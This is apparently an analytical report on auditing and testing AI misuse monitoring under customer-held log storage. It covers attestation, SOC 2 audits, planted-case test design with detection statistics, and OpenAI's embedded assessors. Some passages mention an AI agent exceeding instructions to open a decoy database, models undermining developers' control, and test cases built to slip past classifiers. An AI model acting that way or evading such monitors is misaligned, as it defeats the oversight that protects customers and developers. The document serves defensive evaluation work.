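Tetali, whose USENIX talk covers this type of design, argues that the design gives "stronger, auditable guarantees than from policy alone". This is true of how software handles data, but Tetali also lists software updates and trust boundaries among the unsolved challenges. A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that attestation covers from the parts that people must take on trust. When the customer stores the logs, attestation never covers the people who review alerts.

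### Detection when the developer can't see the prompt

Private Safety Processing protects the stored record, but the prompt still has to pass through OpenAI's servers to be answered, and ordinary servers could expose it to someone with enough access. OpenAI's Private Inference closes this gap by running the model in protected hardware. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of customers, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. The product is in alpha, and OpenAI has given no date for wider release.

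OpenAI's August announcement of Private Safety Processing explains who holds the encryption keys but doesn't mention attestation, so customers may not be able to verify the monitoring software in the way described above. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, therefore overstates the protection for monitoring of stored records when it describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's products as part of a shift from promising not to look at customers' data to building systems that prevent it.

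With Private Inference, OpenAI has to detect misuse without being able to read the prompt at any stage. Neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 reports how OpenAI does this. The obvious design would put the classifiers inside the protected area with the model. After each response, the protected program would encrypt the record and send it to the customer's storage. A second protected program would later analyse the stored records together and send OpenAI the category and severity of any alert.

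Attestation could improve monitoring coverage. If customers' software encrypts each prompt so that only an attested program can read it, nobody can get an answer by diverting the prompt to an unmonitored server. An auditor who had confirmed that the program always runs its classifiers would know that they ran on every request encrypted this way.

Running the classifier in a protected area would also make its mistakes harder to investigate. When a classifier fails on an ordinary server, an engineer can look at the input that caused the problem. In a protected area, the engineer would see an error code and have to reproduce the fault with invented text or ask the customer for help.

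If Private Inference accepts images, the attested program needs a way to send those flagged as suspected child sexual abuse out for a person to review, under the legal exception for such images. An auditor should check exactly which conditions allow this, because a small change to them could let other content out.

### What a controls audit adds

Attestation covers programs, but people decide which measurements are acceptable, who may change the bank's storage settings and who receives alerts at night. A conventional controls audit checks whether an organisation has sensible rules for these decisions and follows them.

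The best-known version for technology companies is SOC 2, an examination by an independent accounting firm. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, so it is much more useful here.

An auditor of the bank's arrangement might ask for a list of everyone who could delete records, check that former employees had lost their access, and look for severe alerts that nobody had opened. At the developer, the auditor might pick 25 of the year's 300 software changes at random and check that a second person approved each one. If 15 of the 300 had skipped approval, the sample would have about a 74% chance of including at least one.

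The audit has to cover both the developer and the bank, because a clean report on the developer gives no assurance about the bank's cloud account. If AWS or Google runs the monitoring, its controls matter too.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable audit report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement, and that an auditor who helped design the controls may not judge them objectively. Both warnings are sound, although Desai's company sells these audits and would benefit from stricter standards. A bank should read the report's scope section before its conclusion.

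Audits of this kind don't usually measure detection. If a control requires someone to close each severe alert within 24 hours, a reviewer who dismissed every alert within a minute would comply. Desai describes a newer service that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification based on technical tests of AI agents, and repeats the tests every quarter. Quarterly tests would also suit monitoring, since both attackers and classifiers change within a year.

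### Designing a test with planted cases

OpenAI's August announcement gives no detection rate for Private Safety Processing. No published test of either company's system has come to light, although one may exist. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues and other researchers tested other detectors, and none of their experiments measured whether a bank's staff would act on an alert.

A planted test case is harmless, pre-agreed activity that imitates misuse. The main obstacle to studying real cases is that sharing them could expose the bank's secrets. The test team writes every conversation in a planted case, so it can show the text to the developer, an outside assessor and a regulator without that risk.

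In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI recommends that a report state what claim the test was designed to check. A suitable claim here would be that moving the records into customers' accounts doesn't reduce the share of misuse stopped within 24 hours by more than 10 percentage points. To test this, the team would run similar cases under developer-held and customer-held storage, using the same models and mixing the cases with ordinary work.

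The cases should cover all the kinds of misuser discussed earlier, as well as interference with the records.

| Planted case | What the test team does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Uses one of the customer's keys from an unfamiliar network to plan a break-in to a dummy company | The customer cancels the key |
| Dishonest employee | Has a volunteer collect the parts of a phishing kit over several sessions | Someone outside the volunteer's team investigates |
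| AI agent exceeding instructions | Runs an agent that tries to open a decoy database | The customer stops the agent |
| Criminal organisation | Sets up a company, buys access and ignores every alert | The developer suspends the company without its help |
| Tampering | Deletes 20 agreed records or blocks the software from reading them | The developer notices and demands an explanation |

The imitation company is the most important case and the hardest to arrange. A few senior people at the developer have to approve it, but the staff who check customers' eligibility and handle alerts mustn't know about it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), it would also show whether Anthropic learns enough from alerts to act when the customer doesn't.

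Each planted case has to get past the classifiers that screen individual requests, or it won't test the analysis of stored records. If those classifiers block 20 of 160 cases, the team should report the 20 separately and calculate the analysis's detection rate from the remaining 140, because counting the 20 as detections could make the analysis look better than it is.

Before the test starts, the team should list the cases in a sealed file and give its hash to an independent coordinator, so that nobody can later drop embarrassing cases or pass off real misuse as part of the test. Reviewers should treat every alert as real until they are about to do something disruptive, such as suspending a hospital or warning an apparent victim. At that point they call the coordinator, who records the time and tells them whether to go ahead.

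### Scoring the results

The team should record whether the software produced an alert, how long after the case's first suspicious step the alert came, and how much longer somebody took to cancel the key, stop the agent or suspend the account. Acknowledging the alert doesn't count as acting on it.

Average response times can mislead if they leave out cases that were never stopped. Suppose one arrangement stops nine of ten cases, five after one hour and four after 20 hours, for an average of about nine hours. Another stops only five of the ten, all after one hour. The second has a much better average even though it failed to stop half the cases. The share of all cases stopped within one hour, 24 hours and seven days is a fairer measure.

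This invented example uses the earlier figures for how many real cases a careful reviewer and a rushed one recognise.

| | Developer-held storage | Customer-held storage, careful reviewers | Customer-held storage, rushed reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Software produces an alert | 133 (95%) | 119 (85%) | 119 (85%) |
| Reviewer recognises misuse | 118 (84%) | 106 (76%) | 40 (29%) |

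Here, moving the logs to customer-held storage lowers the detection rate by 10 percentage points, and having rushed rather than careful reviewers lowers it by another 47. A test that ended once the alert was raised would miss most of this loss.

Planted cases should arrive at all hours, including the early hours of Saturday, and be spread across many customers. The company in the earlier example received 109 alerts a month, so planting 140 cases there would more than double its reviewers' work and change how they behaved. Planting two cases at each of 70 customers avoids this. The result would describe customers in general but give little information about any one of them, since a customer that stopped only half of such cases would still have a 25% chance of stopping both.

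### How many cases are enough

Suppose the software detects 57 of 60 planted cases. The observed detection rate is 95%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 86% to 98%. The result is therefore compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about one attack in 50 to one in seven.

Comparing two arrangements takes more cases. To tell a detection rate of 95% from one of 85%, with an 80% chance of noticing the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the approximate number for each arrangement is:

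(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 137

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates, the middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.10 is the difference the team wants to detect. A slightly more exact formula gives 140 runs per arrangement, or 280 in total.

With only 60 cases per arrangement, the test would miss this difference more than half the time. A developer who runs a small test and finds no statistically significant difference should publish the confidence interval for the difference, rather than announce that customer-held storage doesn't reduce detection. If 57 of 60 cases were caught with developer-held storage and 54 of 60 with customer-held storage, the interval for the effect of moving to customer-held storage would run from a gain of about 5 percentage points to a loss of about 16.

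Running the same cases under both arrangements can reduce the number of cases needed. If 11% of cases were caught only under developer-held storage and 1% only under customer-held storage, about 92 matched pairs would be enough to detect the difference. The team would have to change names and wording between runs so that the software didn't recognise the repeat.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the team wrote 14 attacks and made ten variants of each, the software might catch or miss most variants of an attack together. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants, the 140 cases would provide only about as much information as 25 independent ones. The team should write many different attacks, including some that the classifier's designers haven't seen. Even then, the detection rate applies only to the kinds of attack the team thought of.

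Planted cases are a poor way to measure false alerts, which may be too rare to show up reliably in a few hundred harmless sessions. The customer's ordinary traffic already contains far more harmless sessions than that.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its work from inside the company. They have relevant skills, but OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), a description that doesn't include misuse by customers.

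| Assessor | What it will examine | How it relates to customer-held storage |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect this | Similar questions about detection, but the suspect is the model |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Little |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a monitoring system | The closest, because METR has already stress-tested a monitor with OpenAI |
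| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | It could apply the same scrutiny to tests of misuse detection |

The assessors' access is also limited. Altman pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access Transluce received as not comparable to that of employees. Its staff have six weeks, OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise.

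Some of the terms are still worth copying in a test of misuse detection. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly is essential. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

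Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for misuse detection, because a report on a gap would show attackers how to exploit it. The contract should set a deadline, perhaps 90 days, so that a slow repair doesn't keep the finding secret indefinitely.

Access to OpenAI's offices wouldn't give an assessor access to a bank's storage. The bank would have to agree separately to planted cases and let the assessor see when its staff responded.

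### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

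Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could easily meet the commitment with an audit that covered tests of new models but left out customer-held storage. An auditor hired in December may also have to wait until the end of January for standards to audit against.

Amazon isn't among the six signatories. AWS runs the EFS safeguards for customers who use Claude through Bedrock, so an audit of Anthropic might not cover the software that monitors those customers. Google did sign, and its auditor could examine the monitoring Google runs for its own version of Claude.

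Anthropic and OpenAI could have customer-held log storage verified by adding it to their auditors' contracts. The auditor would check the controls at the developer and at a sample of customers, and a technical evaluator such as METR would run the planted tests. Bank regulators could ask for the results, since they already supervise many of the likely customers.

A bank could start smaller by planting one test case on a weekday morning and another at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, after agreeing the plan with the developer so that nobody suspends its payment service by mistake. Two cases can't establish a detection rate, but they may reveal problems such as weekend alerts going to a former employee.
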